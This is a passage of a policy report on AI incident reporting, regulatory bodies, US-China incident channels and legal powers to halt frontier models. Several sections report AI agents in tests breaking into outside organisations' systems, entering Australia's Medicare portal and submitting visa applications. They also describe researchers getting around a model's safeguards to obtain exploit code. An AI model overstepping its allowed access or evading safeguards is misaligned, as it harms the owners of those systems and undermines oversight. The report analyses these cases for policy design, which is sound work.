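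The tests went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency, so one breach may have gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic notified the three organisations once it had found the breaches. SB 53 required no report, since nobody was hurt. The FRONTIER Act might not have required one either, because it is unclear whether accidentally giving a model access counts as losing control of it. Moran's bill would have covered the unauthorised access, but its seven-day period would have started only when Anthropic found the logs in late July. If the organisations had been warned in spring, they could have fixed their weaknesses and looked for other intruders.

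One of the models involved was not a frontier model, according to Anthropic's witness. Laws with a compute threshold can miss such a case. SB 53 encourages but does not require companies to report incidents with smaller models. Moran's bill would let the Commerce Department cover a smaller model if its capabilities were dangerous enough.

The Australian government waited even longer to learn that an agent had accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. This happened on 18 June, and the government received the report 84 days later, on 10 September. If the developer had noticed the access on the first day, its report would have been due on 21 June under a 72-hour deadline and on 3 July under a 15-day deadline. If it noticed only on 7 September, it would have met even the 72-hour deadline. Earlier notice would have let the government check for exposed records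 and close the route the agent had used.

None of the American laws and bills would have required the developer to send that report to Australia. They name state or federal officials as recipients, and none requires a developer to notify the owner of a system its model has entered. Adding that duty would be simple and would probably help victims more than a shorter deadline for reporting to regulators.

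In September, Google confirmed a breach that had happened in May, at least three months earlier. KQED had pointed out in July that Google DeepMind, Meta and others might have had such incidents without disclosing them. Also in September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. SB 53 would have required a report in either case only if someone had been hurt or the deception clause applied. The EU code could have required a report within five days if the breach was serious enough, but the five days start only when a company becomes aware that its model was involved.

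### Why a shorter deadline may change little

A regulator's wait for a report has two parts:

time until officials know = time to notice + time allowed for reporting

If a company takes 90 days to notice a breach and then has 15 days to report it, officials could wait 105 days to hear about it. A 72-hour deadline would shorten that wait to 93 days, a reduction of only 11%. A deadline that runs from discovery may even discourage a company from looking for breaches, because the reporting period never begins if nobody reads the logs.

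The FRONTIER Act's reporting period starts when a developer learns facts that support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A company therefore can't wait until its lawyers are certain, but the period doesn't start if the facts are in a log that nobody has read. American health-privacy rules are stricter and treat an organisation as having discovered a data breach on the day it would have known about it with reasonable diligence. Congress could use the same test for AI incidents, but it would have to define diligence, for example by specifying how quickly a developer must review alerts from its agents.

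A monitoring duty would address the delay directly. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked the state to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. The duty should also require companies to keep their logs. Anthropic found an April breach in late July, which it couldn't have done if it had deleted its test records after 60 days. Records of billions of agent actions are expensive to keep and may contain users' private information. Test records contain less of it, so they would be a good place to start.

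### What regulators have received

Nobody outside government can tell how many incidents developers have reported to California. Developers and members of the public can submit reports through Cal OES, but the law exempts these from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) noted before the law took effect that the state may share them with the legislature and governor, possibly with redactions. Cal OES must publish anonymised totals every year from 1 January 2027. The FRONTIER Act would require a similar federal report from 2028, but Moran's bill would not require a public summary.

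At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. A count of zero incidents in Cal OES's January summary would not show whether companies are complying, because most of the known incidents of 2026 appear to fall outside the law's definition of a reportable incident. Cal OES could make the summary more useful by also describing incidents that companies disclosed voluntarily and explaining why they didn't meet the definition.

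Public databases capture only some AI safety incidents. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. But *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) points out that the database covers tangible harm from AI systems already in use and does not track near misses or vulnerabilities. A break-in during an internal test enters such a database only after someone makes it public.

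### Lessons from aviation

According to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, the state's 2025 expert report suggested a public registry of AI incidents, similar to systems in aviation and pharmaceuticals. The American aviation industry learned the value of near-miss reports from a crash in December 1974, when TWA flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

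The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots send reports to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The system has received more than two million reports.

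Moran's bill offers broader protection. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer in a civil or criminal case, and no government could use it to regulate the developer. Officials could still act on a report to prevent a risk to national security or public safety, and victims could sue using evidence they obtained independently. The protection would encourage companies to be frank, but it would also stop Commerce from using a pattern of near misses to write a better safety rule for the companies that reported them. The aviation approach suggests a narrower rule that would protect prompt reports of near misses but leave reports of actual harm available to courts and regulators.

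Reports from AI companies are harder to keep anonymous than aviation reports. An aviation report could come from any of thousands of pilots, but only a few companies train frontier models, so rivals could often guess which one was involved. NASA collects reports from individuals as well as airlines. A comparable system for AI would accept near-miss reports from engineers, who may know about problems that never reach the company's lawyers.

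Warnings also have to reach other developers. Anthropic searched its logs because OpenAI's announcement was public. If OpenAI had sent a confidential report to Cal OES and nobody had told other developers, Anthropic might not have looked. SB 53 lets officials send reports to the federal government and state agencies, according to CounselStack, and the FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general receive federal reports. Neither provides for a prompt, anonymised alert to the rest of the industry. Writing such an alert requires analysts who understand both AI agents and network security, and who can spot the same fault in reports from different companies.

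### Too many reports, cautious lawyers and exposed flaws

A broad definition of an incident can produce more reports than analysts can review. If a company runs a million agent tasks a day, and an agent tries to get around a safeguard in one of every 100,000, Moran's bill could require that company alone to file ten reports a day, or 3,650 a year. When Europe's 72-hour rule for reporting personal data breaches took effect in 2018, Britain's data regulator received about 500 calls a week, and roughly a third concerned breaches that didn't need reporting. A developer could report unauthorised access to outside systems immediately and summarise minor attempts to get around safeguards in a monthly file, with totals and a few examples.

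Companies may also report too little because they fear lawsuits or bad publicity. Their lawyers may spend the first days arguing over whether an event meets the definition, and then describe it as vaguely as possible. Both federal bills let a company correct or add to its first report, so it can report before finishing a full investigation. Moran's bill also sets a penalty of up to $2 million a day for violations, which makes it riskier not to report a known incident.

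Definitions also take time to write. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyberattacks within 72 hours, but left the details to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, which missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule. Moran's bill would likewise give the Commerce Department 180 days to decide which models to cover. The FRONTIER Act puts its definition in the statute, so companies would know sooner what to report, though the meaning of "loss of control" would still need clarifying.

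A report can also help attackers if it describes an unfixed flaw. In January 2024 hackers broke into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans, so a government office can't promise that its files are safe. A developer's first report could name the affected product and the systems at risk but leave out the steps an attacker would need. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required software makers to report in similar stages since September 2026. They must send a warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, more information within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

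## Choosing the public body in charge

Somebody in government has to read the incident reports, audits and test results, and know whom to call when one looks serious. No federal law currently gives an American office that job. A public body in this field could have any of five functions:

| Function | What the staff do | What they need most |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Test models, interpret companies' reports, develop better methods | Engineers, computing power, access to models |
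| Rule-making | Turn a statute into detailed duties | Legal authority and time to consult |
| Enforcement | Investigate and penalise violations | Power to demand records, and distance from companies and politicians |
| Intelligence | Find out what foreign developers and attackers are doing | Security clearances and secret sources |
| Crisis coordination | Get several agencies to act together within hours | A direct line to the head of government |

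### Which functions belong together

A body that tests AI models is well placed to write the rules for them, because its staff know which duties would be useless or impossible to meet. It is harder to decide who should enforce those rules. Engineers at a company may tell testers less if the same office can fine their employer, but an enforcement office without testers may not recognise a violation. One solution is to put testers and enforcers in separate teams within the same agency and specify in law what information they share. For example, both teams could receive reports of actual harm, while only the testers received reports of near misses.

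A public body that promotes an industry is poorly placed to regulate it. The US Atomic Energy Commission did both for nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split it after years of complaints that it favored promotion over regulation. In the EU AI Office, some units similarly support European AI research and business while others supervise models.

Intelligence agencies can warn a regulator about foreign models, but they work in secret, so companies and the public can't easily challenge their decisions. An office close to the president or prime minister should coordinate the response to a crisis, because a serious incident could involve hospitals, police and the armed forces at once.

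### Five options for the United States

**A stronger CAISI.** The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to have 184 staff and at least $84 million a year, or about $457,000 per person to cover computing and secure facilities as well as salaries. Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor for 2024. CAISI already has agreements with developers and has tested their models, so money would produce results sooner there than in a new office. But no statute protects it, which is why the White House could rename it and plan to take over three of its senior officials. It also lost two leaders, Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, in the summer of 2026.

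The FRONTIER Act gives nearly all its duties to a new Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department, who would write the rules for safety frameworks, license the independent verification organisations, receive incident and risk reports, and advise on emergency orders. The bill creates the post in a single line of its definitions. It authorises no budget, grants no special hiring powers and allows only very limited fees, and it doesn't mention CAISI. The June discussion draft had given most of these duties to CAISI's director, along with $100 million a year for three years and permission to pay technical experts above the normal federal scale.

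The bill allows 180 days for the main regulations. If finding an Under Secretary and the first staff took four months, about 60 days would remain, and a 60-day public consultation would use all of them. Congress could fix this by restoring the funding and hiring powers from the June draft.

**A new agency** could be a commission with its own budget and several leaders from different parties. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for instance, has five members with staggered five-year terms, and no more than three can belong to one party. But a new agency would take time to set up. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau after the 2008 financial crisis. It opened a year after the president signed the law, and its staff then needed more time to write rules. At the faster of the two rates for AI progress given earlier, the time horizon would grow about 17-fold in that first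 year.

One option is a state office. New York's RAISE Act places one inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. A state can act without waiting for Congress, and its office can carry on if a president closes a federal one. But state officials normally lack access to classified intelligence, and they can't coordinate the response to a national emergency.

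**Existing regulators.** The Food and Drug Administration already has inspectors, legal powers and an understanding of the harm a wrong diagnosis can do. Britain relies largely on sector regulators like this. They are well suited to overseeing particular uses of AI, but no sector regulator would examine a model that a developer uses only for its own research, because it is not a medical device, a car or a financial product.

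The best near-term choice is probably to combine the first two options. Congress would establish CAISI in law as the expert body and make the Under Secretary responsible for rules and penalties, with a duty to use CAISI's findings. Sector regulators would continue to supervise particular uses.

### What existing bodies can do

| Body | People and money | Powers over developers | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
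| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, only some of whom supervise models | Can demand information, test models and restrict their sale; the Commission can impose fines | Oversaw the 2025 code of practice; full powers date only from August 2026 |
| UK AISI | About £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff in 2025 | None; developers give access voluntarily | Detailed public tests of leading models |
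| CAISI | Far below the proposed $84 million a year | None; voluntary agreements | Tests of OpenAI and DeepSeek models, but it no longer publishes its research |
| Super Intelligence Force | Four leaders who also hold other senior posts | None of its own | First met in October 2026 |

The British institute has shown that a well-funded team can learn a lot without legal powers, as long as companies keep cooperating. The European office could continue its work if a company refused to cooperate, though it has fewer specialists for this work than the size of its staff suggests.

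### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI, on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that they answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The force's task includes preventing too much regulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

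The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. That started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology, which ends on 12 February 2027. The force's leaders asked the president's science advisers to report on cybersecurity, biological risks and control of models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) notes that they did not discuss new laws or rules. The force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

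Michael is to build a system through which AI companies would give the government early warning of hacks, breaches and attempts to defeat safeguards. The leaders told companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", but no federal law sets a deadline. Companies still have reason to report promptly, because the FTC can sue companies that deceive customers and the Pentagon can withhold contracts. The consequences of reporting late would therefore depend on what these officials chose to do, and companies couldn't check the rule in advance.

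The force is best suited to coordinating the response to a crisis, because it can reach the president quickly and its members control agencies that would have to act. It has much less technical capacity. Clayton shares a working group on the September accord with the National Cyber Director, whose office has only a few dozen staff, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*.

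The Justice Department has set up its own task force to coordinate AI investigations across the department and serve as its main contact with the Super Intelligence Force (The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*). A company might hesitate to report a near miss to Michael's office if prosecutors could read the report. A written rule on who may see these reports, and for what purpose, would help.

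In Congress, a new bipartisan House caucus plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and inform lawmakers, Lau and colleagues report. The caucus can't compel companies to do anything. A select committee might be able to, but some incoming committee leaders, wanting to protect their own areas of responsibility, have lobbied against one.

### OpenAI's blueprint

On 2 June 2026 OpenAI, a regulated company, published the proposal described earlier for mandatory testing without a power to block release. The proposal would make CAISI permanent, have its director report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet-level official, and give it access to classified computers and to staff from the national security agencies. CAISI's hiring rules would follow those of CHIPS for America, the federal semiconductor programme, so that it could recruit quickly and pay competitively.

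Mandatory tests would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. Developers would publish the findings and explain how they had responded. CAISI would also certify outside assessors, who would periodically examine each leading company's security, internal use of models and progress towards AI that builds its own successors. OpenAI says this progress may be the most consequential safety issue of the coming decade, and that policymakers lack reliable ways to measure it.

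OpenAI would benefit from several of these choices. A federal law would override state laws on the same risks. A developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so a company that disliked testing would gain from a small CAISI budget. The incident clause covers "deployed models", so it would probably have excluded the Hugging Face break-in a month later, which was carried out by agents in an internal test. OpenAI has since asked California to require monitoring during training and testing, which suggests its position has changed.

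Parts of the plan may be sound despite OpenAI's interest in it. The blueprint also calls for annual outside audits, whistleblower protection and no blanket exemption from liability, all of which could cost the company money. Companies also know details of testing that legislators need to learn. Congress could keep the plan for CAISI, extend the incident clause to internal models, and let CAISI pause the time limit on testing once if a developer delivers a model late or withholds access.

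### Pay, independence and control of information

A public body that can't hire good engineers will depend on AI companies to explain their own models. Most American civil servants can't earn a salary above about $200,000, and frontier developers pay experienced researchers several times that. Paying 100 specialists an extra $200,000 each would cost $20 million a year, about a quarter of the proposed CAISI budget. Other civil servants may resent the difference, but hiring people who can't do the work would waste the rest of the budget.

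Short terms of public service, which OpenAI recommends, attract people who wouldn't accept a long career in government. They also increase the risk of capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. An engineer who expects to return to a developer in two years has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm, before joining the government, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Such experience can help an official recognise misleading claims by companies, and it isn't evidence of favouritism. The usual safeguards are to make officials sell relevant investments, keep them out of decisions about former employers and limit what they can do after leaving.

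Clayton may let AI companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). He knows the idea from his time as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. The SEC approves most of that organisation's rules and can overturn its penalties. An AI version would have no equivalent supervisor unless Congress created one, so its members could lower a standard they found inconvenient.

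The risk of political misuse is the strongest argument against putting everything under one official. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, and could presumably dismiss an Under Secretary who produced an unwelcome finding. Fixed terms and separate funding offer limited protection. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission years before his term ended. In February 2025 the acting head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered staff to stop almost all work, although the bureau gets its money from the central bank and doesn't need an annual budget from Congress.

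Supporters of political control reply that voters can't remove an independent regulator who makes bad decisions. This objection is reasonable, especially for decisions about whether to halt a model, but it applies less to test results, which shouldn't change after an election. A law could let elected leaders decide what to do while requiring the expert body to send its findings to Congress unedited. Keeping a few state offices open would provide a second check, which is a reason to oppose the broadest forms of federal pre-emption.

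Michael's reporting system raises the same problem. Anthropic would have to report its failures to an official in the Defense Department, which it has sued over being labelled a supply-chain risk. The reports would also go to a force chaired by the head of American intelligence, and a log of an agent's actions may contain private information about its users. Crisis officials rarely need that much detail, so a testing body could keep the full files and send the officials a short description of the danger, the systems at risk and the help required.

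### A nuclear agency for AI

National bodies can't supervise developers in other countries, so Belfield proposes two international institutions. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would set standards and certify countries that regulate frontier AI properly. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, would stop countries without this certification from importing advanced chips.

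Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries promise not to build nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. An international AI agency could oversee a similar agreement, with access to advanced chips as the incentive. A few factories make nearly all of these chips, many countries want them, and large data centres are about as hard to hide as nuclear plants. The agency would mostly check governments, so it would need far fewer inspectors than one that examined every model itself.

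The comparison is weaker on what inspectors would count. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. That amount changes little from year to year, whereas the compute needed for a given AI ability may fall by two-thirds within a year. Unlike uranium, a stolen model can also be copied endlessly. The best verification methods for AI are still at the laboratory stage, so an agency founded now could certify laws and chip records more confidently than confirm what each data centre was running.

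The chip agreement would also be weaker if China could make its own chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they were allowed to buy because China was developing its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If he is right, the supplier countries' offer of chips would be very valuable for some years.

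Even good inspections don't guarantee action. The IAEA reported North Korea to the UN Security Council in 1993 for breaking its commitments, but North Korea still tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. An AI agency that reported to the council would find it harder to get action, because the United States and China can both veto council decisions against themselves.

### What the United States and China have agreed

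American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. In September 2026 the two governments held an AI dialogue as part of their trade talks for the first time (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). At a summit in Washington later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

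They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes an agreement in principle to explore a system for notifying each other of serious incidents, but its scope and how it would work are still unclear. It is also unclear whether a separate November round of the dialogue took place. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That goes further than the 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither side has announced a way to check compliance, and when a reporter asked what minimal safeguards would mean, Trump said he and Xi had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*).

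The channel's most practical use would be to prevent a misunderstanding. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power grid, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. A prompt explanation from Washington could prevent retaliation, but only if Washington knew what had happened. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need to make their major AI companies report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree on a threshold for notification and probably assign technical staff. Australia waited 84 days to learn that an agent had entered its Medicare portal, and even an instant hotline would not have shortened that delay.

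Bessent, who leads on relations with China, set up the dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). Both men mainly handle economic policy, but Michael's office at the Pentagon is supposed to receive the companies' warnings. A warning would therefore have to pass through at least two American departments before it reached Beijing. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem and agreed in 1987 to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, where duty officers exchange notices around the clock. The United States and China could open similar centers for AI without settling their dispute over chips.

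A broader agreement looks distant. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in the Straits Times article *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in December.

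## Powers to halt a model and the conditions for using them

A government that learns of a dangerous model still needs legal authority to stop it. Suppose a company has one model on sale, a second that is finished but unreleased, and a third in training. Officials could withdraw the first, block the release of the second or stop staff from using it internally, or halt the training of the third. They could also pause the whole field, including the company's competitors.

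Blocking a release costs the developer sales, but customers lose nothing they already had. Withdrawing a released model can disrupt businesses and hospitals that rely on it. In both cases the developer keeps the weights, so its staff can still use the model and a thief can still steal it. Halting training can prevent a dangerous model from being created, but officials have to act on a forecast of what the model will be able to do. Pausing the whole field doesn't give the least careful company an advantage, but it fails if a country with large data centres refuses to join.

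### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced a frontier model off the market without any law written for that purpose. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The order did not cover American users, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality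 in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government acted because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said that the bypass could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the bypass narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. If so, suspending Fable did not keep this ability from attackers.

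The letter cited two legal authorities, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS tell a company that it needs an export licence if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. BIS can do this by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation.

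Neither authority fits the order well. The regulation concerns particular countries, whereas the letter covered foreigners everywhere. The letter also treated access to a model as an export, although a user who asks it a question and reads the answer never receives the weights. BIS had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. The government could argue that users might copy a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that the rules for ordinary software restrict showing source code to a foreigner in the United States but not giving them the finished program, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

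Rozenshtein thinks the government's case is strongest for the weights themselves. But a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the safeguards.

In a letter on 18 June, members of Congress asked Commerce for the legal authority, factual basis and technical evaluation behind its controls (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which left a court little reason to rule on them.

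Commerce loosened the order on 26 June by letting Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners use Mythos. It lifted the rest on 30 June, after 18 days, and users regained access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and to notify them promptly of serious bypasses.

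Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did find the old safeguards that strong, the case for suspending the model was weak. But outsiders have to rely on the company's account of those tests.

The government acted within hours, but it did not publish its evidence or any criteria for lifting the order. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute makes the process transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts.

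### Who could order a halt, and on what grounds

| Measure | Trigger | Who decides | What an order can stop | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export letter of June 2026 (withdrawn) | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Commerce Secretary | Unlicensed access by foreign nationals | Criminal and civil penalties |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | Development, release or internal use | $10 million a day; 10 years in prison for wilful violations |
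| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Loss of control, or unintended conduct causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Homeland Security Secretary | Operation of the model, in whole or in part | $20 million a day |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Breach of the act, or serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk | European Commission | Availability in the EU | 3% of worldwide revenue |

The FRONTIER Act contains the most detailed procedure. Under the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Commerce Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, without a technical assessment. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but does not need that official's agreement. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.

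If the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March, it would lapse no later than 15 April. The developer would have until 11 March to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the Secretary would also choose the hearing officer. A final order would require written findings. One issued on 15 April would last until 14 July, and the Secretary could renew it for 90 days at a time by making new findings.

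Courts could review a final order and cancel it if it was arbitrary or unlawful. They could not review a provisional order before the Secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse, the developer might never get a court ruling on the evidence, so an 18-day suspension like Fable's could go without ordinary judicial review under this bill. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts, which limits abuse, but a company could still lose many of its customers during 45 days off the market.

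It is unclear whether Fable would have met the bill's trigger. The Secretary would have needed to find a foreseeable and material risk of casualties or damage on the scale that California's SB 53 uses. Help with a cyberweapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", and Anthropic could have argued that the help was publicly available because rival models offered it too. But another clause excludes information that is publicly accessible from a source "other than a foundation model", so the Secretary could have argued that rival models' answers did not count as public availability.

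The bill would provide the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit might not have stopped the June letter, because Commerce gave a different reason. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the danger that spies in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. A developer challenging a similar letter would have to prove that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the government's real reason.

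An order would also cover modified versions of the model and, by default, any model later trained in substantial part on its outputs. This would partly close the bill's gap for distilled models.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The Homeland Security Secretary would consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence before ordering a shutdown, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* describes a power that officials could use after an incident. Deaths and damage are easier to prove than a forecast of imminent catastrophe,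 but a power that depends on such proof can be used only after the harm has happened.

The European Commission can ask a provider to fix a breach, reduce a systemic risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it. It can fine a provider that refuses. The AI Act sets no time limit on such a restriction, but the provider can challenge it before the EU's courts, which can suspend the restriction while they consider the case. The Commission can't stop an American company from using the model in the United States.

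Anthropic's draft bill would let only a federal judge halt a model, and only at the Commerce Department's request. A president can't dismiss a judge, and this rule would have prevented Lutnick from suspending Fable by letter. The rule would also make Anthropic's own products harder to halt, and a judge may struggle to assess contested technical evidence overnight. But a court could still act quickly, since federal judges can already grant temporary restraining orders within a day in urgent cases.

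Congress could combine the two approaches by letting the Secretary halt a model for seven days and requiring a judge's approval for a longer halt. Under that rule, the Fable order would have expired on 19 June unless Commerce had persuaded a judge to extend it.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, as its title indicates, targets a kind of AI system rather than a particular company's model. Under such a ban, officials would have to show that a system was superintelligent or would become so, rather than that each model posed an imminent danger. But a developer may not know what a model can do until after training. A ban that also covered the steps towards superintelligence would be safer, though it would restrict much more ordinary research.

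### A model that speeds up research but has harmed no one

Suppose a company has a model that it has never released. The model's agents run most of the company's experiments, research is going 3.6 times as fast as before, and the company is about to use the model to design its successor. No agent has escaped, and nobody has been harmed.

A power over releases would not help with purely internal models, and the EU's power does not reach most of them. The Kill Switch Act would probably not help either if officials have to wait for an incident before acting. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* also describes the Act's shutdown power as applying to deployed models. Lieu's office refers more broadly to systems that "can cause" catastrophic harm, so Congress would need to make the trigger clear.

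The FRONTIER Act explicitly covers internal use, but its list of dangers doesn't include faster research. The listed dangers are help with weapons, serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and evading control. The Secretary could argue that the successor might evade control. The bill's definition of imminence supports this argument because it requires a "present or impending" risk, and a risk can exist today even if the harm is a year away. A court might still reject an order based on what a model might do when that model doesn't exist yet.

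Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge using evidence held mostly by the company. Export law might allow officials to act sooner by restricting foreign employees' access to the weights, but that would slow the human researchers while the AI agents kept working.

The best response would probably be narrower than a halt. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary restrict a model's use for particular purposes or until specified safeguards are in place. An order could let staff keep using the model to write code and look for faults, but not to train its successor until outside evaluators had examined it. Congress would have to add a suitable trigger for such an order, such as agents doing most of the research without human review.

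Even a narrow order could leave the public in more danger than before if a less careful competitor kept advancing while the order was in force. A provisional order followed by one final order could last 135 days. At METR's faster rate, a competitor's time horizon would almost triple in that period.

### Will the power to restrain AI still exist later?

In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that governments may one day want to restrain AI development, that they are losing the means to do so, and that preserving those means now would take few resources. He envisions a system that would prohibit training above a compute threshold, move large groups of chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that would make the threshold useless. People could keep using existing models that are not catastrophically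 dangerous.

Barnett's opening premise is only that governments might want such restraint. That is hard to deny after the US government acted against a model in June 2026, three days after its release. But the case also shows how a government might want restraint by mistake. If Anthropic's tests were right, a minor bypass led to the loss of a product that the company said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A false alarm would do much more harm under a system able to halt the whole field. Barnett wants to keep the option of a halt rather than use it now, so this objection applies mainly to the rules for using it.

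Barnett argues that governments are losing these means, and lists 15 ways this could happen. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible. The hardest to reverse include algorithmic progress, new ways of building AI, and the training of a dangerous model. Deleting such a model would not solve the problem, because training spreads copies of the weights across many chips and saves further copies along the way. Nobody has a method for proving to a rival country that all the copies are gone, so governments would have to monitor every cluster able to run the model, however small.

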